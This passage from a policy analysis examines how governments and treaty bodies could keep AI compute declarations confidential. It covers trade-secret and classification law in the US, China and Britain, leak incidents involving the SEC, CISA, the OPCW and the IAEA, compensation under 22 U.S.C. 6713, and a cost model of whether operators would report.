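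The association has asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon ruling. PhRMA (2026) claimed in its petition that the appeals court had left drug manufacturers with no protected expectation of secrecy. This seems to overstate the ruling, which held only that publication would not "in every instance" upset reasonable expectations. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, the association is asking the Court whether companies in highly regulated industries automatically lack such expectations. Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* that the justices asked the federal government in June 2026 whether they should hear the case.

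The Ninth Circuit also rejected the drug companies' argument that the reporting duty violated their freedom of speech. Because the reports were closely connected to the sale of a product, the court treated them as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily. An operator that uses its chips only to train its own models could argue that its declaration has no such connection.

The AI company xAI has brought a similar challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI claimed that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), the judge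 accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's takings claim too general and abstract.

At a hearing on 18 November, the appeals judges also appeared skeptical of xAI's case and cited the Oregon ruling (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

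Operator A could avoid xAI's difficulty by identifying the exact fact it wants to protect, who knows it and how a rival could use it. But A would have weaker grounds to object to a compute statute that required only confidential reporting than to AB 2013, which requires publication.

### Categories for a compute rule

A would have to make fewer of these arguments if a regulation listed the protected facts in advance. The United States has such a regulation for the Chemical Weapons Convention, 15 CFR Part 718. BIS's *Confidential Business Information* lists 13 categories, which the table below groups and adapts for compute.

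| Chemical category | Possible compute category |
|---|---|
| Financial, sales, marketing and pricing data, excluding shipment data | Financing, chip prices and rental prices |
| Personnel data, and records of people and vehicles entering or leaving | Staff names, visitor records and delivery logs |
| Research and patent data | Training plans, model designs and unpublished research |
| Chemical structures | Model weights and unreleased chip designs |
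| Plant design, processes, technology and operating methods | Interconnects, network diagrams and cooling design |
| Types and quantities of chemicals used, processed or produced | Chip types, counts, serial numbers and utilization |
| Commercial sales, shipments or uses of a chemical | Chip orders, deliveries, tenants and the number of chips each rents |
| Data kept to comply with environmental or workplace-safety rules | Workplace-safety records only |
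| Other trade secrets | Any other trade secret that the operator identifies and explains |

The compute list should name expansion plans separately so that A doesn't have to fit them into a category for orders or research. It should also leave out environmental data, which the chemical rule protects, because European and British law both limit how far authorities can withhold it.

Part 718 also specifies which boxes on the declaration forms contain confidential information, so the company doesn't have to mark them. To protect anything else, including most attachments, the company must explain in a cover letter why it is confidential and how disclosure would probably cause competitive harm. The form for factories making organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's control lists has no automatically protected boxes, although these factories make up most of the sites that countries declare.

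A compute form could automatically protect chip counts, serial numbers, interconnects, tenants and expansion plans. The operator's name and the address of a well-known site would need no commercial protection, but C could ask for protection of its little-known address. Automatic protection would stop A from losing a claim because an employee forgot to mark a box. Officials would still need a way to remove protection from facts A had already made public.

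During chemical inspections, the company must point out confidential information to the American officials who accompany the inspectors. Those officials can have unrelated items covered or removed from view. BIS also explains that the United States marks all facility information in its declarations as Protected, the OPCW's middle confidentiality grade, before sending it to the secretariat. A compute rule could give A's chip count the middle grade and A's expansion plan the highest.

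The chemical law's confidentiality provisions don't cover the notices companies must give the government before they import or export the most tightly controlled chemicals. Export notices have some protection under export-control law, while import notices depend on FOIA exemptions. This gap would be more serious for compute, because the transfer notices in the MIRI draft would together reveal much of A's expansion plan. A compute rule should therefore protect transfer notices in the same way as declarations.

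## When can declared data be classified as a state secret?

Unlike trade-secret law, which protects a company's commercial interest in secrecy, national security classification protects the state's interest. It can therefore cover a fact with little commercial value, such as the address of an obscure site, and leave out one that matters greatly to a company. In the United States, classification exempts a record from the Freedom of Information Act and generally limits access to people with a security clearance.

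Two other systems are easy to confuse with classification. Controlled unclassified information is an American label for unclassified government records that a law or policy requires officials to protect. A treaty body can have its own confidentiality grades, such as the OPCW's three. The word "confidential" adds to the confusion because it is both a general term for business secrets and the name of the lowest level of American classification.

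| | National classification (US) | Controlled unclassified information | Treaty grade (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for protection | A leak would damage national security | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires protection | A leak would harm the treaty, a state or a private party |
| Who applies it | Officials with written authority | Federal agencies | The declaring state or the secretariat |
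| Who must follow it | Officials and others with authorized access | Federal agencies, and outsiders who agree to it | The secretariat and member governments |
| How long it lasts | Usually 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions | Until a date or event that the agency sets | Indefinitely, unless the state sets an end date |

### The American conditions

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 still governs classification in the United States. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, confirmed that the order defines the rules. ISOO's posts from that autumn, including *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026*, also cite it.

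The text of the order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), allows classification only if four conditions hold:

- The official has written authority to classify.
- The US government owns or controls the information, or the information was produced by or for it.
- The information concerns a subject on the order's list.
- The official reasonably expects a leak to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

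National security means national defense and foreign relations, including defense against international terrorism. The classification level rises with the expected damage, from Confidential for damage to Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified.

### Operator A's declaration

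The ownership condition limits how far classification can restrict A. The Commerce Department can classify the copy that A files because it controls that copy, but it doesn't own or control the spreadsheet in A's offices that the figures came from. A could probably keep telling lenders and customers how many chips it has. The order doesn't define "control", so the department could argue for a broader reading, but a company that counted its own chips for its own purposes would have a strong counterargument.

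Congress could go further and restrict information about clusters regardless of who created it, as the Atomic Energy Act does for certain information about nuclear weapons and materials. Without such a statute, a licensing system could still bring A partly under the executive order. The order requires licensees that create information they believe needs classification to protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Under the MIRI draft's 14-day notice rule, the chips could arrive before the agency decides.

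A's declaration would easily meet the subject condition. The order lists the vulnerabilities or capabilities of installations and infrastructure, and scientific, technological or economic matters. Both must relate to national security. A cluster that can train advanced AI models fits both descriptions.

The damage condition is harder to meet. Satellite images already put A between about 86,000 and 168,000 H100-equivalents. To classify the exact count of 120,000, an official would have to explain what an adversary could do with that figure but not with the range. By contrast, a diagram showing that all of A's power passes through one substation would identify a weakness that a saboteur could use. The MIRI register doesn't include such a diagram, but inspectors might collect one. Agencies must mark which parts of a document are classified and, where practicable, put a small classified part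 in a separate addendum. The department could therefore classify the diagram and leave the rest of A's file unclassified.

A's expansion plan is its most commercially valuable information, but the higher land and chip prices A might face if the plan leaked are not damage to national security. The order also forbids officials to classify information to "restrain competition" or to prevent embarrassment to an organization. This ban depends on the official's purpose, so the department could not classify A's plan to keep it from A's American rivals. It could classify the plan because a foreign military might use it to time an attack, even though A would also benefit commercially. Officials who knowingly or negligently misuse classification face sanctions, including loss of the power to classify, but the order gives competitors no right to enforce the ban in court.

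The department could leave A's declaration unclassified and reconsider classifying it after a journalist asked for it. The order allows this if the department has never officially released the information, but a senior official must direct the decision document by document. Classifying it again after an official release is much harder, because the department must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. A chip count on a public website would almost certainly fail that condition. A leak doesn't automatically end classification, so officials could still be barred from discussing a figure that newspapers had already printed.

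### The whole national register

Unclassified facts can become classified when someone puts them together. The executive order allows this if the compilation reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't reveal and that meets the usual conditions for classification.

In the three-operator example, the register would list 164,000 H100-equivalents and show that A's single site holds 73% of them, a share that no single declaration reveals. An official could describe the damage concretely, since an attacker with the complete register would know how much of the country's capacity they could destroy at one site.

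This argument would be weaker if all three declarations were public, because anyone could add them up. It would be stronger for a real register under the MIRI draft, with many small clusters that outsiders have never mapped. The national authority could then keep the complete database on a classified system while its staff handled most individual declarations on ordinary ones. The authority would need a rule on how many entries an employee could copy before the extract became classified.

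### Declarations from other states

American officials could classify another country's declaration more easily than A's. The executive order covers "foreign government information", which includes anything a foreign government or an international organization of governments supplies expecting it to be kept confidential. The order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of such information damages national security, so officials wouldn't have to explain how a rival could use a particular chip count.

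The United States must protect foreign government information at least as well as the supplier requires. It can keep the foreign marking if that is adequate, or assign an equivalent American one. When the supplier's requirements are modest, the order permits lighter handling than the lowest American level normally requires, including access for people without a clearance who need the information for their work. This would help officials who handle information classified at a treaty body's middle grade.

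The same definition could cover American declarations, because it extends to information that the US government produces under an arrangement with other governments or an international organization, if the arrangement requires confidentiality. A national declaration that the Commerce Department compiled from operators' reports could qualify, depending on the treaty's wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to keep declarations confidential, but the MIRI draft doesn't. A clause like the Convention's in a compute treaty would give American officials a firmer basis for classifying their country's declaration.

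### Controlled unclassified information

The controlled unclassified information label is a better fit for most of A's commercial data. An agency can use it without evidence of damage to national security, but must point to a law, regulation or government-wide policy that requires protection. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act could provide that basis while it remained in force, as could a confidentiality clause in a new compute statute.

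In a September 2026 notice, ISOO (2026) required agencies to mark such information consistently, train the people who handle it and set a date or event for ending the controls. For example, A's chip count could lose protection after two years, while the address of a little-known site could stay protected until the site closed. Agencies must also have a process for resolving challenges to the label.

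Controlled unclassified information is less protected than classified information. The label doesn't exempt a record from the Freedom of Information Act, so the department would still need a separate exemption to withhold it. The label also carries no penalty of its own, because ISOO's notice leaves sanctions to the law or policy behind each type of information. If that law sets no penalty, a careless official may face only workplace discipline. People who handle the information don't need a security clearance, so the government may know less about them.

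The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), directly binds only the executive branch. Others have to follow it only if an agreement requires them to. Before sending A's declaration to the secretariat under this label, the Commerce Department would need an agreement or treaty provision requiring the secretariat to protect the declaration.

The United States already combines different kinds of protection for AI models. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets companies volunteer their models for government testing. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, agencies would develop classified benchmarks for dangerous hacking abilities, while confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements would cover the companies' models. A compute register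 could follow the same pattern by classifying the analysis of the country's weak points and keeping company declarations unclassified but controlled.

### The same chip count in China and Britain

China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, which took effect on 1 May 2024, covers more than the American order. Article 2 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), as translated by Lexis China, defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests". Officials must identify them through legal procedures, and for a given period only a limited number of people may know them. "Interests" can include more than defense and foreign relations, and Article 13 mentions secrets in the national economy and in science and technology.

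Article 2 also doesn't require the state to own or control the information, so a private Chinese operator's own chip count could be a state secret. According to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, the law mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, but multinational companies that deal with these organizations also have to take care.

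A Communist Party body, the Central Protection of State Secrets Leading Group, decides what counts as a state secret and who may disclose it, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The law firm warns that the law's vague wording gives officials wide discretion in enforcement. A regulation that took effect in September 2024 reduces the uncertainty somewhat by requiring bodies with classification authority to draw up lists of secrets, as China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) explains. The lists would help an operator only if it could find out whether they included chip counts.

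Even a count that isn't a state secret might be a "work secret". Article 64 of China's State Secrets Law requires government bodies to protect information they create or acquire in their work if a leak could have adverse effects. A filed declaration would probably qualify. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that this category is aimed mainly at government staff rather than foreign companies, but concedes that it adds ambiguity.

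"Classified" has a different meaning in Britain, where the government has three classifications (Official, Secret and Top Secret) and Official covers the great majority of its information, including routine business. A's chip count would probably be Official with an added "Sensitive" marking, so it would have a British classification but no American one, even if both governments handled it in much the same way. The British marking doesn't decide a freedom-of-information request. To withhold the count, the authority would have to rely on an exemption, and the exemptions for national security and for confidential information from other states both require it to weigh the public interest.

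Suppose an operator in each country declares 120,000 H100-equivalents and a journalist asks for the figure two years later. The American agency might release it because the agency could no longer show that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. A British authority might release it after weighing the public interest. In China, officials could keep it secret and punish an operator's employee for revealing it.

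### Unequal secrecy between treaty partners

This difference would give Chinese companies an advantage if China and the United States exchanged declarations. They could read old American chip counts in published records, while American companies would have no comparable access to Chinese figures. The American government would probably have to protect China's declarations as foreign government information, so it couldn't publish them in response. American operators might then press their government for equal secrecy, which would make both countries' registers harder for the public to see.

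A treaty could reduce the problem by setting a minimum period of secrecy for each type of fact. If the parties agreed to keep chip counts confidential for three years, an American declaration would have the same protection abroad as a Chinese one for that period. Congress could write the same period into the compute statute so that a freedom-of-information request couldn't force earlier disclosure. China could still keep its own figures secret for longer, but after three years they would be less useful to a competitor.

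A government could also use national secrecy as an excuse for incomplete reporting, by claiming that its law forbids it to declare a cluster used by its military. Under general treaty law, a state can't use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, but an official could still face prison at home for sending a state secret abroad. Each country's law would therefore need to authorize transfers to the secretariat. The American order already lets an agency pass another agency's classified information to an international organization of governments if a statute permits it or the originating agency consents.

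### The case for secrecy

A complete register could guide spies as well as attackers by showing which facilities are worth infiltrating. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo directed American agencies to protect advanced AI models and the data centers that run them from foreign adversaries. Listing the locations and capacities of all those data centers in a poorly protected database would work against that aim.

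Classification can protect a site's address for up to 25 years. It also puts the register on separate, closely monitored systems that are harder to attack than a government email account. The strongest reason to classify the data is that a leak may be irreversible. A government can compensate a company for a leaked trade secret, but it can't undo the leak once an enemy knows where the country's data centers are.

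The argument is less convincing for large sites that Epoch AI and others already map. American classification would also keep the register from terrorists and criminals, but perhaps not from the foreign governments most capable of attacking A's site. Those governments might be treaty members, and under an arrangement like the OPCW's they would receive the declarations lawfully. If they are the main concern, limiting what the secretariat passes on would matter more than classifying the American copy.

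### The costs

Price (2018) reported an official estimate that the American government spends more than $18.39 billion a year on its whole classification system. A compute register would add only a small fraction of that, but every official who used a classified register would need a clearance and access to approved computers. An organization wouldn't need cleared employees just to file its own figures, but it would need them if the government wanted to discuss a classified inspection report with it. A university with three eight-chip servers might have nobody suitable.

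Such a report could also limit what A said about its own site. A cleared engineer who learned from the report of a weakness in the power supply might not be allowed to tell the company's insurer or the contractor who could fix it. The problem would be much greater if Congress extended classification to A's own records, because A might then have to stop telling investors and customers how much computing power it had, which helps it raise money and sell its services.

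Classifying the register would make it harder for outsiders to check the government's work. Most congressional staff would need clearances to see it, and state legislators deciding whether A should have another 100 megawatts would usually have no access. Researchers couldn't compare their satellite estimates with the official figures, so an undeclared cluster might go unnoticed for longer. They could ask for a declassification review, but ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for a decision from the government's final review panel, more than half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. A chip count released after years in that queue would be of little use for checking current declarations.

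Classification could also delay inspections. The MIRI draft gives a state 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection team, whose members would mostly be foreigners without American clearances. If the team needed a classified site plan, officials would have to redact it or find someone with the authority to release it. A delay of a few days could give an operator time to stop a forbidden training run and delete the evidence. The government would therefore need to decide in advance which documents each type of inspector could see, and authorize officials on site to hand them over.

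## What happens when a government or treaty body leaks declared data?

Secrecy laws and classification markings can't protect a declaration if the office that holds it has poor security. Since no compute register exists, the best evidence comes from what has happened to sensitive files that companies and countries gave to other regulators and treaty bodies. In one case, a hacker stole information about company earnings from an American regulator, and traders profited from it. The other cases are less clear. An American agency can't rule out that an intruder read its files on chemical plants, Dutch intelligence officers stopped an attack on the OPCW, and Iran accuses the IAEA of leaking information to Iran's enemies.

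### Earnings stolen from a regulator

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file their results with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a system called EDGAR. They can send a test file beforehand to check that EDGAR will accept the real one. Some companies put their actual, unpublished results in the test files.

The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past EDGAR's login controls in 2016, copied test files and passed them to traders in the United States, Ukraine and Russia. The traders bought or sold shares shortly before each company announced its results. They did this ahead of at least 157 announcements from May to October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per announcement.

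The SEC has confirmed the intrusion, but its account of the trading comes from a civil complaint. Three of the nine defendants settled, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020). The SEC also reported that a federal court entered a default judgment against Ieremenko and one trader in July 2021. Courts usually enter default judgments when defendants don't respond, so this one doesn't mean that the evidence was tested at trial.

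The SEC noticed the intrusion in 2016 and promptly fixed the software flaw, according to an SEC statement quoted in *Cyberattacked*, by the law firm Bracewell. It took much longer to discover the trading. *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* (Clayton, 2019) recalls that Clayton learned of the intrusion in August 2017, shortly after becoming the SEC's chairman. The SEC told the public the following month, about 11 months after the last of these trades, and began a wider program of security improvements. Hunton's *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach* (2017) cites a government audit that found 26 unresolved security deficiencies as of September 2016.

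The $4.1 million was the traders' gain, and the investors on the other side of their trades probably bore most of the loss. The SEC asked the court to make the defendants pay penalties and return their profits with interest, but it did not seek damages for the companies.

The stolen files were optional tests, not mandatory declarations. But a compute register could have the same weakness if operators tested a new reporting website with their real chip counts. The national authority could prevent this by requiring invented figures in tests.

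### Files on chemical plants

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American computer networks and vital facilities. Its Chemical Security Assessment Tool held reports that plants with dangerous chemicals had to submit under an antiterrorism program. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the reports included addresses, the quantity of each chemical, security weaknesses, and details of fences and alarms. Companies also submitted the names and birth dates of people who needed access to restricted areas, so the government could check them for terrorist links.

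From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to a device that connected outside users to the system, and installed a program on the device for running commands. CISA took the system offline when it discovered the intrusion. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the device or copied any files. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not include the keys.

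CISA nevertheless warned that someone might have seen the information. Its letter to the companies was dated 20 June, 146 days after it discovered the intrusion (CISA, 2024). CISA notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

No one has shown any loss from the CISA intrusion. The agency offered 18 months of identity protection to the people whose details companies had submitted for vetting. It had to ask the companies to warn those people, because it had no authority to collect their contact details. It also told the companies to maintain their security measures and advised account holders to change any password they had used elsewhere. Its notice offered the companies no compensation.

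The case is good evidence for encryption, though CISA was investigating its own system. It also supports deleting old records, since the oldest personal details dated from December 2015, more than eight years before the intrusion.

### The attempt on the OPCW

In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers traveled to The Hague on diplomatic passports, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. They parked a rented car beside the OPCW's headquarters, with an antenna in the trunk pointing at the building. The equipment could break into wireless networks and capture users' login details. Dutch intelligence officers stopped the operation on 13 April, while the equipment was running, and escorted the men out of the country.

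The Dutch government says this prevented a hack of the OPCW's systems, so no company data is known to have been lost in this attempt. Russia denied planning a hack, and its foreign minister called the trip routine (NL Times, *Spies in Netherlands for "routine trip", Russia says*, 2018). The photographs, equipment and travel records the Dutch described make the denial hard to believe.

The OPCW (2018) said it had seen more hostile online activity since the start of that year, and that it had told its members and taken countermeasures. The Russian officers also had train tickets to Switzerland and had researched a Swiss laboratory that works with the OPCW. A compute treaty body would have to protect its contractors as well as its headquarters.

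As an OPCW member, Russia already received the declarations that the secretariat shares with all members, so its officers were presumably looking for something else, such as internal messages or investigation files. Giving governments one another's declarations therefore doesn't remove their reason to spy on the treaty body.

### Iran and the IAEA

Iran's complaints combine a documented mistake, frequent leaks to journalists and much more serious accusations that remain unproven.

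After an inspection of Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, two IAEA inspectors mistakenly took some pages describing the plant's design to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's on-site office. The IAEA returned the pages 12 days later and expressed regret. According to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the pages described part of the interior but contained nothing that would compromise the plant's security. Iran called the incident a breach of its inspection agreement and barred the two inspectors. The IAEA replied that it had not breached confidentiality.

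The following month, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow. Nothing in the IAEA's account connects the pages with the attack. Still, the mistake shows that keeping documents on site works only if someone checks what inspectors take with them when they leave.

Confidential IAEA reports also reach the press. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog raises proliferation fears over Iran sites* (2026) was based partly on one that AFP had seen. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, an Iranian ambassador complained that such reports contained too much detail and reached journalists before the agency declassified them. Because the reports go to member states, either a government or an IAEA employee could have leaked them. Some of these leaks probably do little harm, since the IAEA released its report of 3 September 2025 eight days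 later.

Iran's most serious charge is that the IAEA has helped Iran's enemies find people and sites to attack. In 2011 an Iranian envoy said the IAEA had made nuclear scientists into targets by naming them in a report (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). That complaint was about deliberate publication, but an Iranian diplomat quoted in *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (Singh, 2025) accused IAEA staff of leaking addresses that Israel used to kill 16 scientists and researchers. In September 2026, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (IRNA, 2026), from Iran's state news agency, repeated the claim that leaks had helped saboteurs.

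Iran published documents in June 2025 to support its allegation that the IAEA had colluded with Israel. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that Iranian sources said the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, described the release as an attempt to discredit the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, before a vote on Iran. Iran and Israel both had strong reasons to shape public opinion just before a war.

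That month, Grossi in turn accused Iran of having obtained IAEA documents some years earlier, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining IAEA Documents Is Bad, Shows Poor Cooperation, Grossi Says*. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that his agency claimed "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied them. The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) called this slander and said the agency had offered no proof. If Grossi was right, Iran could have learned from the documents what inspectors knew about it. Under a compute treaty, a government with similar access could learn which undeclared clusters the secretariat suspected and move the chips.

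Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025, after the attacks. It later let inspectors into most undamaged facilities, but in February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable", according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In June 2026 the IAEA still had no access to some of the most important sites, AFP reported. Iran's letter cited threats and acts of aggression, so the loss of access can't be attributed mainly to leaks. But the agency had already lost two experienced inspectors because Iran distrusted how the IAEA handled information.

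### Matching the protection to the leak

Theft by outsiders and leaks by a government call for different defenses. Encryption can stop a thief from reading stolen files, but it can't stop a government from leaking a readable copy it received under the treaty.

| How the data gets out | Example | Most useful protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider breaks in | EDGAR theft; possible access at CISA | Encryption with separately stored keys; early deletion | A thief may steal a real user's login |
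| An employee passes it on | Iran's unproven charge against IAEA staff | Limited access, logs and criminal penalties | Staff remember what they read |
| Staff mishandle or publish it | The Fordow pages | Exit checks and a second reviewer before publication | Nobody can recall every copy |
| A government misuses its lawful copy | No proven example in these cases | Sharing conclusions instead of full declarations | The government can hide what it did |

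The attempt in The Hague shows why a treaty body needs several of these protections at once. The Russian equipment was meant to capture login details, and an intruder with an employee's login can read whatever that employee can. If each employee could open only a few operators' files, one stolen login wouldn't expose the whole register.

If another government passed operator A's expansion plan to a rival company in its own country, access logs would be of little help to the operator, because they would record only a normal delivery of the data to a member state.

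Prompt notice would help with every kind of leak. If A added its planned 120,000 H100-equivalents at 30,000 a quarter and learned of an intrusion after 146 days, as the chemical companies did, it would already have installed about 48,000. After 11 months, roughly the delay in the EDGAR case, it would have installed about 110,000 and would have little chance to change its suppliers or schedule.

### Who pays under American law

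United States law is unusually detailed on leaks of chemical companies' data. Because the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, Congress made the U.S. government liable for them in 1998 (22 U.S.C. § 6713). The same act set prison terms for officials who leak the companies' data.

A company can bring a takings claim if OPCW staff, or American officials acting under the treaty, take its property without fair compensation. The statute treats their conduct as action by the United States for a public purpose, so the government can't argue that it isn't responsible for what a foreign inspector does. Claims over $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, and ordinary federal trial courts can also hear smaller ones.

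Companies can also sue over torts, meaning wrongs such as negligence or theft of trade secrets for which a court can award damages. In either type of case, the government cannot claim sovereign immunity, its usual protection from being sued without its consent.

The burden of proof is fairly favorable to companies. In a takings case, the company must first present enough evidence that an act or failure by OPCW staff led to the unauthorized release or taking of its proprietary information. The government then has to disprove the claim. To decide whether the company has met its burden, the court considers how valuable and important the information is, how easily others could get it, whether trade secrets or patents protect it, and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

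A company must notify the State Department, which serves as the national authority, at least a year before filing a takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year the department must seek redress through diplomacy and any other suitable means. The waiting period doesn't count toward the deadline for suing.

American taxpayers pay at first, but the U.S. Code makes it government policy to recover the money from those responsible. The Attorney General can seek repayment in foreign courts and international tribunals. If an inspector acted on his own country's orders and that country refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue it in Washington.

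For at least ten years, the United States must block the assets of a foreign OPCW employee whose conduct made the United States liable, and stop American banks from lending to that person. The same sanctions apply to a foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. A foreign government that did so can lose arms sales, military financing and most aid for at least five years. The President can waive sanctions on a government for national security reasons, and any offender may have its sanctions suspended by paying full compensation. A separate rule denies visas to current or former OPCW staff whose deliberate leaks caused losses for which the United States was liable, and to their spouses and minor children.

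It is unclear whether any company has ever brought a claim under section 6713. Without a decided case, nobody can be sure how much evidence a court would require or how it would value a leaked business plan.

### Where the American statute falls short

Section 6713 covers only the Chemical Weapons Convention, so operator A would need a similar law for compute. Replacing "chemical" with "compute" in the text of Section 6713 would leave several problems.

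If a hacker stole the data, as happened with EDGAR, A would have to argue that the secretariat's poor security was itself a failure that caused the loss, because a hacker is neither an American official nor an employee of the treaty body. It would help that the tort provision and the burden-of-proof rule both mention omissions, but the main grant of jurisdiction over takings refers only to actions. A compute law should state whether it covers careless security.

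The statute would be even harder to apply if a foreign government misused its own copy. If a Chinese official received A's declaration lawfully and passed it to a Chinese company, neither American officials nor treaty staff would have caused the leak. The sanctions on governments apply when a government has encouraged someone to disclose information without authorization, and it isn't clear that they cover a government that passes on its own copy. Even if they did, a president might hesitate to sanction China over one company's chip orders if doing so could endanger the treaty.

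A could try to sue the company that received its plan. Section 6713 gives American businesses a right to sue foreign companies that obtain or use their property because of wrongdoing by treaty staff or American officials. This would help if a secretariat employee had sold the plan, but probably not if the foreign government had leaked it. A would also have to collect any damages, which would be difficult if the foreign company had no assets in the United States.

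An operator in a country with no equivalent of section 6713 would have fewer options. If the compute treaty copied the OPCW's rules on liability and staff immunity, the operator probably could not recover its losses from the treaty body or the employee responsible. Governments are usually immune from such claims in other countries' courts. The operator would have to rely on local law against its own country's officials or on its government to negotiate compensation, and the government might not give priority to a claim from a small operator like C.

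### A leak of operator A's expansion plan

Suppose an employee of the secretariat sells A's expansion plan, which would double its capacity, to one of A's suppliers. A has already fixed the price of half the $3.9 billion expansion. If suppliers then raise their quotes by 3% on the remaining $1.95 billion, A would pay an extra $58.5 million.

A might not be able to claim the whole amount. If suppliers raised prices for similar buyers by 2% over the same months, A could attribute only the remaining 1%, or $19.5 million, to the leak. A's best evidence would be dated quotes from before and after the leak, prices paid by other buyers, and access logs showing who had opened its file. A would also have to rule out an ordinary business leak, since the builder and electricity company knew parts of the plan.

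Other losses would be harder to prove. A rival that saw the plan might release its next model sooner and win some of Company A's customers, but it might have done so anyway after studying satellite images. Company A would have to show how many customers it would have kept without the leak. If traders used the plan to buy Company A's shares, the investors who sold too cheaply would have a more direct loss than the company.

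The amount A could recover also depends on the kind of claim. Takings compensation normally reflects the market value of the lost property, so A would need to show what someone would have paid for the secret plan. Tort damages can cover more of the financial consequences, such as higher chip prices and the cost of changing suppliers. Because the plan would be nearly worthless by the end of the one-year notice period, a court would need to value it as of the date of the leak.

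A court could order a rival to delete its copy of the leaked data and stop using it, but it couldn't make the rival's managers forget that A would soon have 240,000 H100-equivalents, or easily undo orders they had already placed with suppliers. An American court's order might also have little effect on a company in China.

A could limit the damage by changing its plan. It might split its next order between two suppliers, delay a delivery or put some of the chips at another site. This would make the leaked document less accurate, but the expansion would be slower or more expensive. If A is a listed company, it could also announce the expansion so that anyone trading on the leak loses their advantage, but then every supplier and competitor would know about it.

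## Does weak protection make companies resist reporting?

A company that expects a leak and little compensation for it may withhold its declaration or leave things out of it. Industry groups often make this argument when a government proposes a new reporting duty. It is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect. In the closest existing parallel, energy reporting by European data centers, only about a third of eligible sites filed in the first round, even though the law required officials to keep each site's figures secret.

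### A model of the decision

A simple model compares the expected cost of reporting with the expected cost of withholding. A company reports if:

(chance of a leak × loss from the leak) + cost of reporting < chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a leak would cost operator A $200 million and preparing a declaration costs $1 million. The national authority has a 50% chance of detecting a missing declaration, and the fine is $15 million. These numbers are invented.

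| Chance of a leak | Expected leak loss | Cost of reporting | Total | Expected fine for withholding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million | $7.5 million | Withhold |
| 2% | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million | $7.5 million | Report |

Reporting and not reporting cost A the same when the chance of a leak is 3.25%, so A would report if better security brought the chance below that. With a 5% chance of a leak, A would still report if the fine were above $22 million or the chance of detection were above 73%. Collecting fewer sensitive facts would also lead A to report if it reduced the possible loss to less than $130 million.

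A loss of $200 million is probably a high estimate for A. In the earlier example of a leaked expansion plan, suppliers raised their prices by 3% and A paid an extra $58.5 million. If that were the whole loss, A would report unless the chance of a leak was above about 11%. The model should also count only the extra harm that a declaration could cause. A rival that can already estimate A's chip count from satellite images gains less from a leak of the exact number.

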